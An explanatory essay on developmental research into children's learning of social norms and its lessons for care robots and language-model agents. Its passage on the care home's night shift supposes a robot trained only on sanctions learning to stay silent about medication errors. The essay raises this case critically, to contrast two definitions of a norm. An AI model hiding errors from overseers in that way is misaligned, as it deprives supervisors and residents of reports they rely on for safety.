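# How children learn social norms, and what AI systems should copy from it

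## What a social norm is and why children are proposed as a model for AI

A social norm is a shared standard for what a group's members should or should not do in a given situation. Most norms are unwritten, and people pick them up by living in the group. Young children do this early and with little instruction, and some researchers now look to them for ideas about how robots and other AI systems could learn the norms of the communities they enter.

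*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a new employee's first day at a care home. The employee must learn where to walk in the common room without disturbing residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up when snacks arrive. No handbook covers this, so the employee learns by watching others and from the looks and remarks that follow a mistake. Most people would expect this to be difficult at first, but would also expect a new colleague to learn it fairly soon. A care robot starting work there faces the same task.

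### Norms and their neighbors

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as a group's rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, kept in place by social pressure and sanctions. A sanction is any penalty people impose for breaking a norm, such as a frown, a refusal to cooperate, exclusion from the group or physical punishment. Compliance is acting as the norm requires.

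Mere regularities are one of several things that resemble norms but differ from them. In *Children’s Acquisition and Application of Norms*, the developmental psychologists Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) give the example of a town where people go to the bakery on Saturday mornings. English speakers may call that "the norm", but a person who stays in bed has done nothing wrong. Someone who merely predicted that the neighbors would go to the bakery should revise the prediction if they don't, whereas someone who thinks people ought to queue and sees a man push in faults the man and keeps the expectation.

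A social norm differs from both a preference and an instruction. A resident who takes tea without sugar has a preference, and does not think that everyone else should do the same. An instruction applies only to the person who receives it. If the manager tells the newcomer to mop the corridor at four, the newcomer has nothing to infer and nobody else has a reason to pick up a mop. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Reading the Room* with AI systems in mind, because a system that obeys a rule somebody has spelled out has shown that it can follow instructions, but not that it can learn norms.

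Law is harder to separate from social norms. A fire code that forbids locked exits binds everyone in the building, much as a norm would. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that law requires an identifiable person or body that says which acts are wrongful and settles doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. The snack queue has no such authority. Hadfield and Weingast reject the usual view that state enforcement distinguishes law, pointing to medieval merchant guilds, whose members lived under something very like law without a police force.

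Schmidt and Rakoczy list four features that norms have in common:

- A norm sets a standard of correctness, an ideal against which people can compare what somebody actually did.
- It has normative force. It gives people a reason to act, and they can still do otherwise, which nobody can do with gravity.
- It is general. The norm of standing in line at a grocery store applies to any shopper in any such store.
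- It is relative to context. Using a hand is correct in handball and a foul in soccer.

A social norm can be both general and relative to context because it has a scope, meaning the set of people and situations to which it applies. It holds for everyone within that scope but may mean nothing outside it.

### A definition built on punishment

Computational work tends to start from a simpler definition by Hadfield and Weingast. A group has a norm when its members agree on which acts are punishable and enough of them are willing to punish those acts.

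Their model shows why both parts are needed. Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller. In each period the seller can do something profitable that may harm a buyer, and a buyer can respond only by staying away for the next period. Losing one buyer for a period is not enough to deter the seller, but losing both is. Each buyer, however, has a private view of what counts as a breach of contract and cannot see the other's view, so neither knows when the other will join a boycott. A public classification that both consult removes this doubt. A buyer who stays away also loses a period's trade, so each will take part only if the public classification matches that buyer's own view often enough to make deterrence worth the loss. If this holds for both buyers, the seller is deterred, even if no one has any moral feelings.

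Hadfield and Weingast built the model to explain law. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell extend it to unwritten norms, where the classification is implicit and the only way to discover it is to watch which acts people avoid and which acts get them into trouble. They say the framework appeals to AI researchers because it assumes nothing specifically human about the members of the group. It is also easy to code. In *NormGym*, a simulated world in which a newcomer must discover a hidden rule, the norm is a function that returns 1 for a permitted move and 0 for a forbidden one, and every 0 triggers a public sanction.

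The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but not always. Suppose the night staff at the care home shun anyone who reports a medication error to the manager. Everyone knows that reporting is punished this way, and enough colleagues will take part. Yet each of them privately thinks that reporting is right, and joins in only for fear of being shunned next. By the punishment-based definition, silence about errors is a norm of the night shift, and a robot that learned only from sanctions would learn to keep quiet. By Schmidt and Rakoczy's criteria, the silence is closer to a shared threat, because they hold that normative force does not reduce to coercion, and nobody on the shift regards silence as correct.

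Hadfield and her co-authors are aware of this gap. They borrow Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded observer whom a moral person consults. Smith's moral person wants to avoid deserving blame as well as receiving it, an idea the bare definition does not contain. There is still a practical case for using that definition. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, the philosophers Westra and Andrews point out that researchers disagree about which state of mind makes a norm a norm, such as representing a rule, feeling a certain pressure, or sharing a goal with the group. They propose starting with patterns of conformity that social pressure or sanctions help to maintain, since people with different theories can at least agree on when they see such a pattern.

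The care robot needs normative competence, a term that comes from the punishment-based account. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define it as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behavior that caused them and adjust one's conduct. Attribution is often the difficult part. A resident who frowns at the robot does not say whether it moved too fast, took the wrong route or came at the wrong hour. Wynn and colleagues note that much human sanctioning is similarly uninformative, consisting of silence, avoidance or a quiet withdrawal of cooperation.

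### How machines could learn a norm

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. After each action it receives a number as its reward, and it shifts its later choices toward the actions that earned more. In *NormGym*, sanctions are deducted from the newcomer's reward, which at each step is R = R_task − λω. R_task is the reward for the newcomer's own task, ω is 1 if the community has just sanctioned the newcomer and 0 if not, and λ is a positive number that sets the size of the deduction. Such a learner can come to avoid a forbidden corner of the room without representing a rule about corners, but it has to enter the corner, probably many times, before it learns from the deductions to stay away.

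Bayesian inference means revising the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted what the learner observed. Suppose the care robot considers two rules about the television equally likely. Either nobody may change the channel during the news, or only residents may change it at all. A nurse then switches channels during a quiz show and nobody objects. That silence was likely under the news rule, say with probability 0.9, but less likely under the residents rule, say 0.3, because the nurse would have broken it. Multiplying each starting probability of 0.5 by the matching figure gives 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing 0.45 by their sum raises the probability of the news rule to 0.75, which the robot has learned without breaking any rule itself.

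A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions step by step in an environment. The model was first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. At each step, the program gives the model a description of the situation, carries out the action it chooses, and adds the result to the description. In *NormGym*, such an agent spends 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other characters, and keeps a written statement of its current hypothesis about the hidden norm. The model's network does not change during those steps, so anything the agent learns about this community has to fit in the text the model is given.

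### The argument for the child as a model

The case for copying children rests on four premises.

1. Many norms are local, arbitrary and changing, so nobody can write them all into a machine beforehand.
2. Children learn such norms from sparse evidence.
3. Engineers can build or train into machines whatever makes children able to do this.
4. A machine so equipped would behave acceptably.

In *Alignment is social*, a talk about how to make AI systems behave as people want, Hadfield (2025) argues that a person dropped into any human community, at any point in history, could work out its norms by observation, without arriving with a list of them. Hadfield argues that developers should give AI systems this general capacity instead of trying to fill them with lists. The talk is about people in general, but children are a clearer example because a three-year-old lacks an adult newcomer's decades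 of experience with other groups. Schmidt and Rakoczy conclude that children already have a robust understanding of norms by the age of two or three, based on evidence that includes children's unprompted protests when someone else does something the wrong way.

The general idea is much older. Turing (1950), which introduced the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence, suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult's. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that it would be manageable to program and could learn the rest through education. Part of that education would use punishment and reward. Events shortly before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and events before a reward more likely. This is an ancestor of reinforcement learning, and Turing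 saw its main weakness. A pupil who receives only rewards and punishments can get no more information than their number allows, so a child who had to discover the text of a poem this way would be punished many times. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, a language in which the teacher could give orders.

Turing's child machine learns from a teacher, and hardly at all from the conduct of a group. Turing mentions other children only as an obstacle, because they would make excessive fun of the machine if it were sent to school. Hadfield and her co-authors count mockery among the punishments that sustain a normative order, so a machine that has to learn norms would learn partly from the teasing.

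The premise about engineering is open to doubt. Turing's guess that a child's brain contains little mechanism has not been confirmed. Westra and Andrews survey theories that propose a dedicated system for acquiring norms, and others that rely only on general processes such as reinforcement learning. They think people use a mix of mechanisms that varies from norm to norm and from person to person. If they are right, there is no single device in the child to copy, and an engineer would have to decide whether each component is worth including. Some of the general processes already run in machines, which may make the task less daunting.

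The last premise has several gaps. A machine may learn a norm and not comply with it, or comply with a norm that it would be better to break, as on the night shift. People may also hold machines to different norms from their own. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports such a difference in two standard experiments on sharing money. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, and then both get nothing. People thought a language model dividing money on someone's behalf should be neither stingy nor too generous. They did not object when a model responding to an offer enforced fairness. A robot that copied human conduct perfectly could therefore still violate the norms people hold it to.

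### The objection from pretraining

Most social norms may already be in the text used to train language models, which challenges the premise that nobody can write the norms in beforehand. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example AI safety researchers used in 2016, a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The example seemed to show a deep problem, because the designer would have to turn every such piece of common sense into a reward formula. A language model can infer without special training that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to somebody, and a designer can just tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

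There is good evidence for the objection. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviors with 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate the appropriateness of the resulting 555 combinations, with each person rating 50. GPT-4.5 estimated the average ratings, and its estimates were closer to them than any participant's own ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat between 96 and 99 percent of the participants. The comparison favors the models somewhat, because they were trying to predict the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. The models also made some odd errors. GPT-4.5 put reading in church at 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, while the Americans put it at 6.4. Even so, a robot with this knowledge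 would start its first day in an American care home already knowing a great deal about what Americans consider appropriate.

A language model would be less prepared for the norms of other societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, three of the same researchers (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who had rated 150 everyday scenarios. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior. Across societies, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When no society was named, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to their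 own estimates for the United States. Prompts in the local language helped a little.

This limits the objection but does not refute it. Eriksson and colleagues cannot tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to draw it out, and newer versions of the models they tested already exist. Better training might close the gap between countries, but it is much less clear that it could close the gap between individual care homes. No training set records how the residents of a particular care home line up for snacks, and none could if they settled on the arrangement last month. Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which groups formed or changed a norm within a single episode of repeated interaction. Hadfield makes the same point about entirely new rules, which a newcomer may be the first outsider to encounter.

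*NormGym* tests only this remainder, by using rules that no model could have read about. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its errand without a violation in 90.7 percent of trials when Li and colleagues told it the rule, and in 44.0 percent when it had to infer the rule from the community. Most of its difficulty was therefore in working out the rule. The test is deliberately hard because every norm in it is arbitrary, whereas many rules in a real care home follow from things a model already knows, such as that frail people fall easily. None of these studies measures what proportion of everyday norms a model could work out from what it already knows.

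The premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than its supporters sometimes claim. Pretraining gives the newcomer good starting probabilities for many norms, but it needs local evidence to correct them. The manager could speed this up by writing the robot a list, and the result with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a list would help a good deal. The list would cover the television, but not how close to stand to someone in conversation, which is Leibo and colleagues' example of a norm that people recognize and enforce but cannot state precisely.

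## How children infer a norm from one demonstration

A newcomer without a list of norms must infer them from what people do. Three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm after watching an adult do something once. Most of the evidence comes from a method that Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello introduced in *The Sources of Normativity* (2008). Psychologists still disagree about what ability the method measures.

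### The protest method

An adult shows a child an action with some unfamiliar objects, and the child has a turn. Then a hand puppet called Max, operated by another experimenter, does something different with the same objects. The experimenters film the child and count the objections. They score an objection as normative if it contains normative vocabulary, as in "No! It does not go like this!" An objection such as "Take the stick!" counts only as an imperative protest, which is weaker evidence that the child has inferred a norm, because a child who enjoys watching the stick might say the same.

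Researchers cannot interview children this young, so they had often relied on imitation as evidence. But a child can copy an adult without thinking of a norm. The child may like the effect, may be doing what people usually do with such an object, or may want to please the adult. These motives explain much less well why a child would correct somebody else. A child who corrects the puppet Max is applying to him a standard learned for the child's own turn. The child is therefore treating the standard as general, and Schmidt and Rakoczy list generality among the features of norms. The child also has no obvious stake in how a puppet plays.

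A child might still object just because they dislike the action. To check for this, the experimenters also have Max perform the same action in a setting where it is not a mistake. A child with this motive should object in both settings.

In their first experiment, Rakoczy and colleagues tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German daycare centers. One game used a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a building block, and two pieces of wood that fit together to make a bat. The adult pushed the block into the gutter with the bat and called this "daxing", a made-up verb. The adult also tilted the board so the block slid in, and treated this as an accidental mistake. Max then announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally good and named neither, and Max said only that he was going to show the child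 something. Every child did two tasks in each condition.

The three-year-olds made more normative protests when tilting was a mistake than when it was not. The two-year-olds showed no reliable difference on that measure (p = 0.26). When the researchers counted imperative protests as well, both age groups objected more in the game than outside it.

A second experiment required children to keep track of context. Each child first built with some blocks in the ordinary way, then learned a game in which players rolled one block like a die and posted others through holes in a wall. Max then announced either that he would dax too or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built with the blocks. Another 24 three-year-olds objected far more when he had said he would dax. A further 24 two-year-olds, who played simplified games, showed the same pattern but used almost no normative words. The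 mistake in this experiment was the most familiar thing anyone could do with blocks, which matters for the dispute over how children infer norms.

### What an objection might mean

Some critics think a child's protest is not enough to show that the child has inferred a norm. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, offer three other reasons a child might object. Max says he will dax and then does something else, so the child may be reacting to the mismatch between his words and his action. An adult introduced the game, so the child may be defending the adult's authority. Or the child may think Max cannot dax properly and be trying to help.

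Some evidence supports the last of these. Brandl and colleagues describe an experiment by Tunçgenç and others in which the puppet had its hands tied together and complained that it could not hold the stick. Children helped it more, but they made no fewer of the remarks that researchers code as normative protest. "It does not go like this" can therefore be advice. The standard procedure may encourage such advice, since it begins with warm-up tasks in which Max makes practical mistakes and the child gets used to correcting him. In the 2008 study, children who intervened more in the warm-up also protested more later (a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 after allowing for age). Some of the children who said nothing may just have been shy.

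Another objection, made in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, is that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so studies of games reveal little about how children come to understand social norms. The objection has some merit, because someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, while someone who pushes into a queue is still queuing, though badly. Brandl and colleagues are more lenient, accepting that the rules of a game can have normative force and pointing out that children at least appear to enforce them.

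The control condition does not rule out Brandl and colleagues' three explanations. In the game but not in the control condition, Max contradicts his own announcement, departs from what the adult laid down and seems to need help, so each of the three could lead children to protest more in the game. Later experiments ruled out some of these explanations by changing what the adult and the puppet said.

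### Which cues matter

In the 2008 study, the adult named the action and said "oops" at the alternative, which more or less told the children that there was a right way. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello removed these cues in their 2011 study, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. Nobody named the game or mentioned a rule. Max said only "Now, I have that", so nothing he did could contradict his announcement.

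The researchers tested 64 three-year-olds in four groups of 16. Every child saw an adult perform the same action, but the researchers varied whether he engaged with the child and how well he seemed to know the objects. For half the children, the adult sat at their table, addressed them by name and looked at them three times during the action. The other half saw a stranger perform it at a separate table without looking at anyone. In the "recognizing" version, the adult took the objects briskly from his own box and went through the action as if it were routine. In the "inventing" version, he came across a strange box, said "Huh, what's that?", and shrugged as he went through the steps.

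Children objected much more often when the adult had seemed to know the objects, but whether the adult had addressed them made no measurable difference. On average, they objected in 2.47 of 4 tasks after the confident performance and in 1.13 after the improvised one. Of the 32 children who saw the confident version, 29 objected at least once, compared with 17 of the 32 who saw the improvised one. These figures include both normative and imperative protests, so they are not counts of children who said "must".

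The theory of natural pedagogy, developed by the psychologists Csibra and Gergely, holds that eye contact and similar signals prompt a child to treat what follows as general knowledge. The children in this study generalized just as readily from a stranger who ignored them, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. However, Butler and co-workers (2015) later concluded that young children do use pedagogical cues in this kind of inference, so the question may still be open.

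The children also fully copied the adult more often after the confident performance, in an average of 2.56 tasks compared with 1.75 after the improvised one. They may therefore have objected simply because Max did not do what they had just done. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues looked separately at the trials in which a child had copied the adult fully. Children objected in 70 percent of these trials after the confident performance and 42 percent after the improvised one. When children had copied only partially, the figures were 48 and 16 percent. The adult's manner therefore had an effect beyond its influence on copying. But children objected only once in the 20 trials where they had not copied the adult at all, which suggests that their own actions also matter a good deal.

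Even after the improvised performance, children objected in roughly a quarter of the trials. Schmidt and colleagues thought the warm-up might have put them in a critical mood. They also considered the possibility that young children assume by default that what adults do follows a norm. They called such children "promiscuous normativists", after an earlier description of children as "promiscuous teleologists", who see a purpose in all kinds of things.

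In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from an adult's action even when the adult did nothing to indicate one, either by what they said or how they acted. The children also enforced the norm when a third party acted differently. The term "promiscuous normativity" now refers to three-year-olds' tendency to infer norms in this way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, in *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*, describes the children as finding rules where adults see none.

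The tendency has limits. In the 2008 study, children rarely objected when the adult had shown two actions as equal options, and in the 2011 study, almost half of those who saw the improvised version never objected. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that children might infer no norm at all from a clear accident or an action marked as one person's quirk. Children seem to look, at a minimum, for a sign that somebody acted on purpose. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) give intentional action as their example of such a minimal cue in discussing the 2016 study.

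This could go wrong in the care home. While wiping the table, a nurse puts the television remote on a high shelf, deliberately and without hesitation. A robot with a three-year-old's tendency might conclude that the remote belongs there, and correct the next resident who leaves it on the sofa. The nurse's confidence shows only that she has done this before, not that anyone else does it. Schmidt and colleagues similarly say that the adult's ease with the objects in their study could have come from personal habit.

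### Norms that children make up themselves

Adults supplied the action in all these studies. In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) instead asked 128 five-year-olds to invent a way to play with a toy while puppet peers were present. Some children invented it together with the puppets, some invented it alone and the puppets then played along, and the rest invented it and played it alone. Afterwards, a new puppet used the toy the "wrong" way.

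The five-year-olds protested at similar rates in every condition, including the solitary one. A second study of 64 three-year-olds found that they protested too, but less often. The wording of the instructions also made no apparent difference, whether they were to create a game with rules or just to come up with a way to play.

These results weaken the explanation based on authority, because no adult had told the children how to play. But they make it more plausible that children who protect a private way of playing from a stranger are just used to it from a minute earlier and dislike the change, and aren't treating it as a norm. If children were reasoning about rules, one might also expect the word "rules" to have made some difference.

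### Infants who cannot yet object

Protest requires some language and the confidence to interrupt, so children might understand norms before they can protest when someone breaks them. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, taught toddlers a simple game-like action with an adult partner and found that they already corrected the partner for departing from it. The researchers see this as personal enforcement between partners of how "we" do things. Children begin to enforce norms impersonally, with phrases about how one does it, at around their third birthday.

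Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, showed short cartoons to 11-month-old infants. One character knocked two balls together, a second did the same, and the first greeted it happily. Then a third character either knocked the balls together or threw them in the air, and the first two either welcomed it or growled and turned away. The cartoons covered all four combinations of action and response, so the group sometimes rejected a character for conforming and sometimes welcomed one for being different.

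The infants' pupils widened more at these two odd endings than at the expected ones, a sign of surprise. Neither the new action nor the angry reaction had this effect by itself, so plain novelty is a poor explanation. The effect was fairly large, but it came from only 29 infants. The researchers also replaced the half-second baseline in their registered plan with a two-second one to keep more trials. Looking times at the final scene showed no such pattern.

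Longer looking would still not have shown whether the infants understood a norm. Looking time and pupil size both register surprise, which shows only that the infant expected something else. An infant who expects a dropped ball to fall will stare if it hangs in the air, but need not think that the ball has done something wrong. In the same way, an infant may have learned that groups *will* growl at those who act differently, and be surprised when one doesn't, without any view about whether they *ought* to. Köster and Hepach acknowledge this descriptive reading and note that pupil size did not directly measure the infants' own evaluation of anybody, though they prefer to speak of an implicit understanding of norms.

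Even on the cautious reading, the infants connected a group's disapproval with the action that preceded it. That involves detecting a sanction and attributing it to the right behavior, which are two of the three parts of normative competence. Both abilities would be useful in a care robot.

### Norm psychology or general learning

In their review *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, Rakoczy and Schmidt attribute these abilities to an early "norm psychology". They argue that conventional norms exist only because a community jointly accepts them, so a child must be able to share in that acceptance to grasp one. This takes shared intentionality, the capacity to form goals and attitudes as a "we" as well as an "I". Michael Tomasello, a co-author of most of the protest studies, has long argued that this capacity sets humans apart, and Rakoczy and Schmidt agree that chimpanzees develop nothing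 close to it. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that children correct others because they identify with their group and care about it running smoothly. Rakoczy and Schmidt leave open the large question of whether children learn rules by the same mechanisms as they learn ordinary regularities.

The philosophers Sripada and Stich had made a bolder proposal in 2006, that humans inherit two mechanisms specialized for norms. One detects signs of a norm and infers its content. The other stores the norm, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish violators.

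The psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects this inheritance. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, explains early compliance and enforcement by processes that also help animals find food or acquire skills. Applied to a child who protests against Max, the explanation has three steps:

1. The child copies the adult because adults have smiled on copying before, and because repeating something seen a minute ago feels familiar. With enough repetition, the action becomes pleasant in itself.
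2. Max does something else. This produces a prediction error, a gap between what the child expected and what happened, and such gaps tend to be unpleasant. The child also misses the approval or warm feeling that the expected action would have brought.
3. The child tries to restore the expected course of events, using whatever has worked on people in the past. Words like "No!" and "must" have worked well. Heyes calls them "pushy words".

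In this account, children acquire rules only later, as they begin to represent what other people expect of them. Adults and other children talk constantly about what one may and may not do, and from this talk the child builds a way of thinking about norms. Heyes calls the result a cognitive gadget, a specialized mental skill that people inherit through culture, as they do reading. Some of the evidence is that children who use more words such as "must" and "should" tend to have parents who use more of them, and that scores on tests of moral reasoning rise with years of schooling. Both findings are correlations, and the first could partly reflect the genes that parents and children share.

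Heyes uses the single demonstration as an argument against the norm psychologists. A child who has seen one person do something once has no evidence that it is common or that anyone approves of it. If the child's "must" really expressed a rule, the rule would have no basis, and such normativity would be more "perverted" than promiscuous. This argument goes too far, because a learner who already expects most deliberate adult actions to follow some norm (in Bayesian terms, one with a high prior for norms) can reasonably infer a norm from one example. The learner will often be right if most such actions do follow norms.

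Another of her arguments is harder to answer. People of all ages mix up what is common with what is right. Heyes cites experiments in which researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons like "that's not allowed". A mechanism built specially to detect norms should be better at telling them apart from behavior that is merely common.

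### The replies to Heyes

Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy accept much of the case against Sripada and Stich, but they deny that it leads to an account as minimal as Heyes's and place their own view between the two. They say that shared intentionality is an ordinary capacity with many uses besides norms, but that it already involves some sense of getting things right. They point out that many protest studies controlled for familiarity, and that children's objections depend on whether an action breaks a rule, not just on whether it is unusual.

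In the experiment with the blocks, Max built with them in both conditions. This is a familiar use of blocks, yet three-year-olds objected mainly when he had said he was joining the game. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, varied the location instead of the announcement. Objects had their usual use at one location and a special use in a game at another, and the usual use was a mistake only at the game location. Three-year-olds took account of this difference too.

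So a simple dislike of unfamiliar actions cannot explain the protests. Heyes's account can still explain them, because the processes it describes register how often and how recently an action has occurred *under similar circumstances*. Building is unexpected after someone says "I'm going to dax", or at the table where people dax, however common it is elsewhere. But if a child's expectations can depend on what someone has just announced, the explanation is no longer very lean, and it becomes difficult to say what result would count against it.

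In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, her reply to the commentaries, Heyes (2023) puts the burden of proof on the researchers who study shared intentionality. She admires their work but says that they mostly look for confirmation. They predict more protest in one condition than in another, find it, and count this in favor of their theory without asking whether a rival theory predicts the same. Controls for familiarity help only if they are part of a test in which the two theories predict different results.

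If children enforce rules because of a sense of "we", they should protect a rule they made and followed alone less strongly than a shared one. In a later study by Wolf and colleagues, which had a different purpose, five-year-olds protected their solitary rules no less strongly. A defender of the "we" explanation could say that puppet peers were in the room, or that by five children apply this sense of "we" to everything. General learning is a simpler explanation, since all the children had just practiced the action.

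In another commentary on Heyes's account, *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, Monsó and Moore (2023) ask who would qualify as a normative agent. Female fruit flies copy one another's choice of mates, which creates local traditions. Monsó and Moore point out that flies would have norms if conformity through social learning were enough, while requiring language would rule out normative animals by definition. Heyes replies that compliance and enforcement are together sufficient for implicit normativity, so some animals may well qualify if others in their group reward or punish the behavior.

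Monsó and Moore also ask where normative language came from. "I do not like your behavior" expresses a feeling, while "Your behavior is inappropriate" appeals to a standard beyond the speaker. Children can learn the second kind of sentence from adults, but someone must have been the first to use it with that meaning. Heyes concedes that a full account needs much more on language, though mainly on how it shapes children's thinking.

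Two further replies would change what is in dispute. *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes* (Kish Bar-On and Lamm, 2023) extends Heyes's approach to how people think about groups, which the rival account treats as part of the foundation. The philosopher Joshua Knobe suggested that people may have a single kind of representation that mixes how things are with how they ought to be. In that case, a three-year-old starts with "is" and "ought" combined and has to learn to separate them, rather than leaping from one to the other. Heyes welcomes the idea, which fits the music experiments well and would explain why a single action is enough for a child to infer a norm.

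### What an engineer would build

An engineer who sided with Sripada and Stich would build in an expectation of norms. The care robot would start with a template, "members of this group, in this situation, do this," and begin filling it in whenever somebody acted on purpose. Its typical mistake would be to treat a single deliberate act, such as putting the remote on the shelf, as a norm. The middle position would require a more sophisticated robot, one that can take part in joint activities and represent a goal as shared, and nobody in this debate has specified those abilities in enough detail to program them.

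On Heyes's account, the robot needs general abilities to predict and to learn from reward, a bias to attend to faces and voices, and a strong response to approval, but no component for norms. Most of the work would go into its upbringing. People would have to react to what it did, and later talk with it about what is allowed and why. Such a robot would make different mistakes. If a resident moved to another chair, it would treat the move as an error because it was unexpected. If enough people began skipping the snack queue, the robot would come to expect that and stop treating it as a violation.

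Language-model agents don't fit either plan well. Their training text contains a great deal of talk about what people should and should not do, which comes last in Heyes's account of childhood. They have had little of what comes first, the years of smiles and scoldings in response to their own actions. This may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so much worse in *NormGym* when it had to infer the rule than when somebody told it the rule, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

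Heyes proposes two experiments that could distinguish general learning from a grasp of rules. In one, the experimenters make Max's deviant action as familiar as the adult's. If prediction error drives protest, children should object less as the deviant action becomes more familiar, whereas familiarity should make little difference if they are applying a rule. In the other, the experimenters first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning explains their protest, the children should then object when Max copies the adult.

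The second experiment is less decisive than it looks, because a child rewarded for doing the opposite might conclude that doing the opposite is the rule here. A norm psychologist would then expect the reversal too. The first has a similar weakness, since children who often see people tilt the board without anyone minding have some reason to think that tilting is allowed. An experimenter could instead make tilting familiar for a reason unrelated to play, for instance by having the adult tip the board to clear it after every round, at the same table and with the same block. Children should then become more tolerant of Max's tilting if they track only how often things happen there, but go on objecting if they understood that the adult was clearing the board.

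Engineers could also run a version of the test without children. They could train a general learner, with no built-in expectation of norms, on a stream of approval and disapproval like a toddler's. Then they could show it one new action, performed either confidently or hesitantly, and see whether it objects to a deviation more often after the confident performance, as the three-year-olds did. Success would show how a mind might learn norms, but not that children learn them this way. Heyes makes the same point about models in general. Knowing one way a mind might learn norms could still be enough for building a care robot.

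## How programs infer a rule from a few observations

In most programs that infer norms, the programmer decides in advance what form a norm can take, and the program fills in the details from what it observes. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) describes "open" communities of programs, where a visiting program receives no list of norms and needs an algorithm to detect them. Some of the models it reviews represent a norm as a single digit, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. That is enough for studying how a norm spreads through a population, but a care robot also has to find out what the norm is.

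### What a learned norm must contain

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) set out what a robot would have to store. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do the same. Unlike Hadfield and Weingast, they leave punishment out of the definition, because a community could have a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce.

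A stored norm therefore needs an action, a context, a force (required, forbidden or permitted) and a degree of certainty. The care robot might store, with fairly high certainty, that changing the channel during the news is forbidden.

Most norms would be useless without their context. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one is supposed to do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 percent of the norms people mentioned applied to just one scene. A norm's force also comes in degrees, since an action can be frowned upon without being forbidden, so Malle and colleagues represent it as a number from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). They represent certainty as an interval around that number, and tie the interval to how widely the community complies. The interval could therefore be wide because the robot has watched only two residents, or because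 it has watched a hundred and half of them ignored the rule. Further observation would help much only in the first case.

Evidence for a norm can come from explicit instructions, patterns in people's behavior, the consequences of that behavior, and approval or disapproval. Malle and colleagues doubt that a robot could learn enough just by watching. People who comply with a prohibition usually do nothing that an observer could notice. And when many people do the same thing, they may simply want to. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. One clue is that the people in line wait even though they would all rather be served at once. Malle and colleagues noted that no algorithm of the time could use this clue. They recommended giving robots a starting set of norms, which the robots would update by observing people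 and asking for advice.

### Belief intervals

Two of the same researchers had already worked on a way to store uncertain norms. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) used Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence, to give each norm two numbers instead of one probability. The lower number, called belief, is the support for the norm. The upper number, called plausibility, is 1 minus the support against it. The gap between them shows how much the evidence leaves unsettled. A single probability of 0.5 could mean either that the robot has no evidence about the norm or that it has plenty of evidence, evenly split. The interval is [0, 1] in the first case and [0.5, 0.5] in the second.

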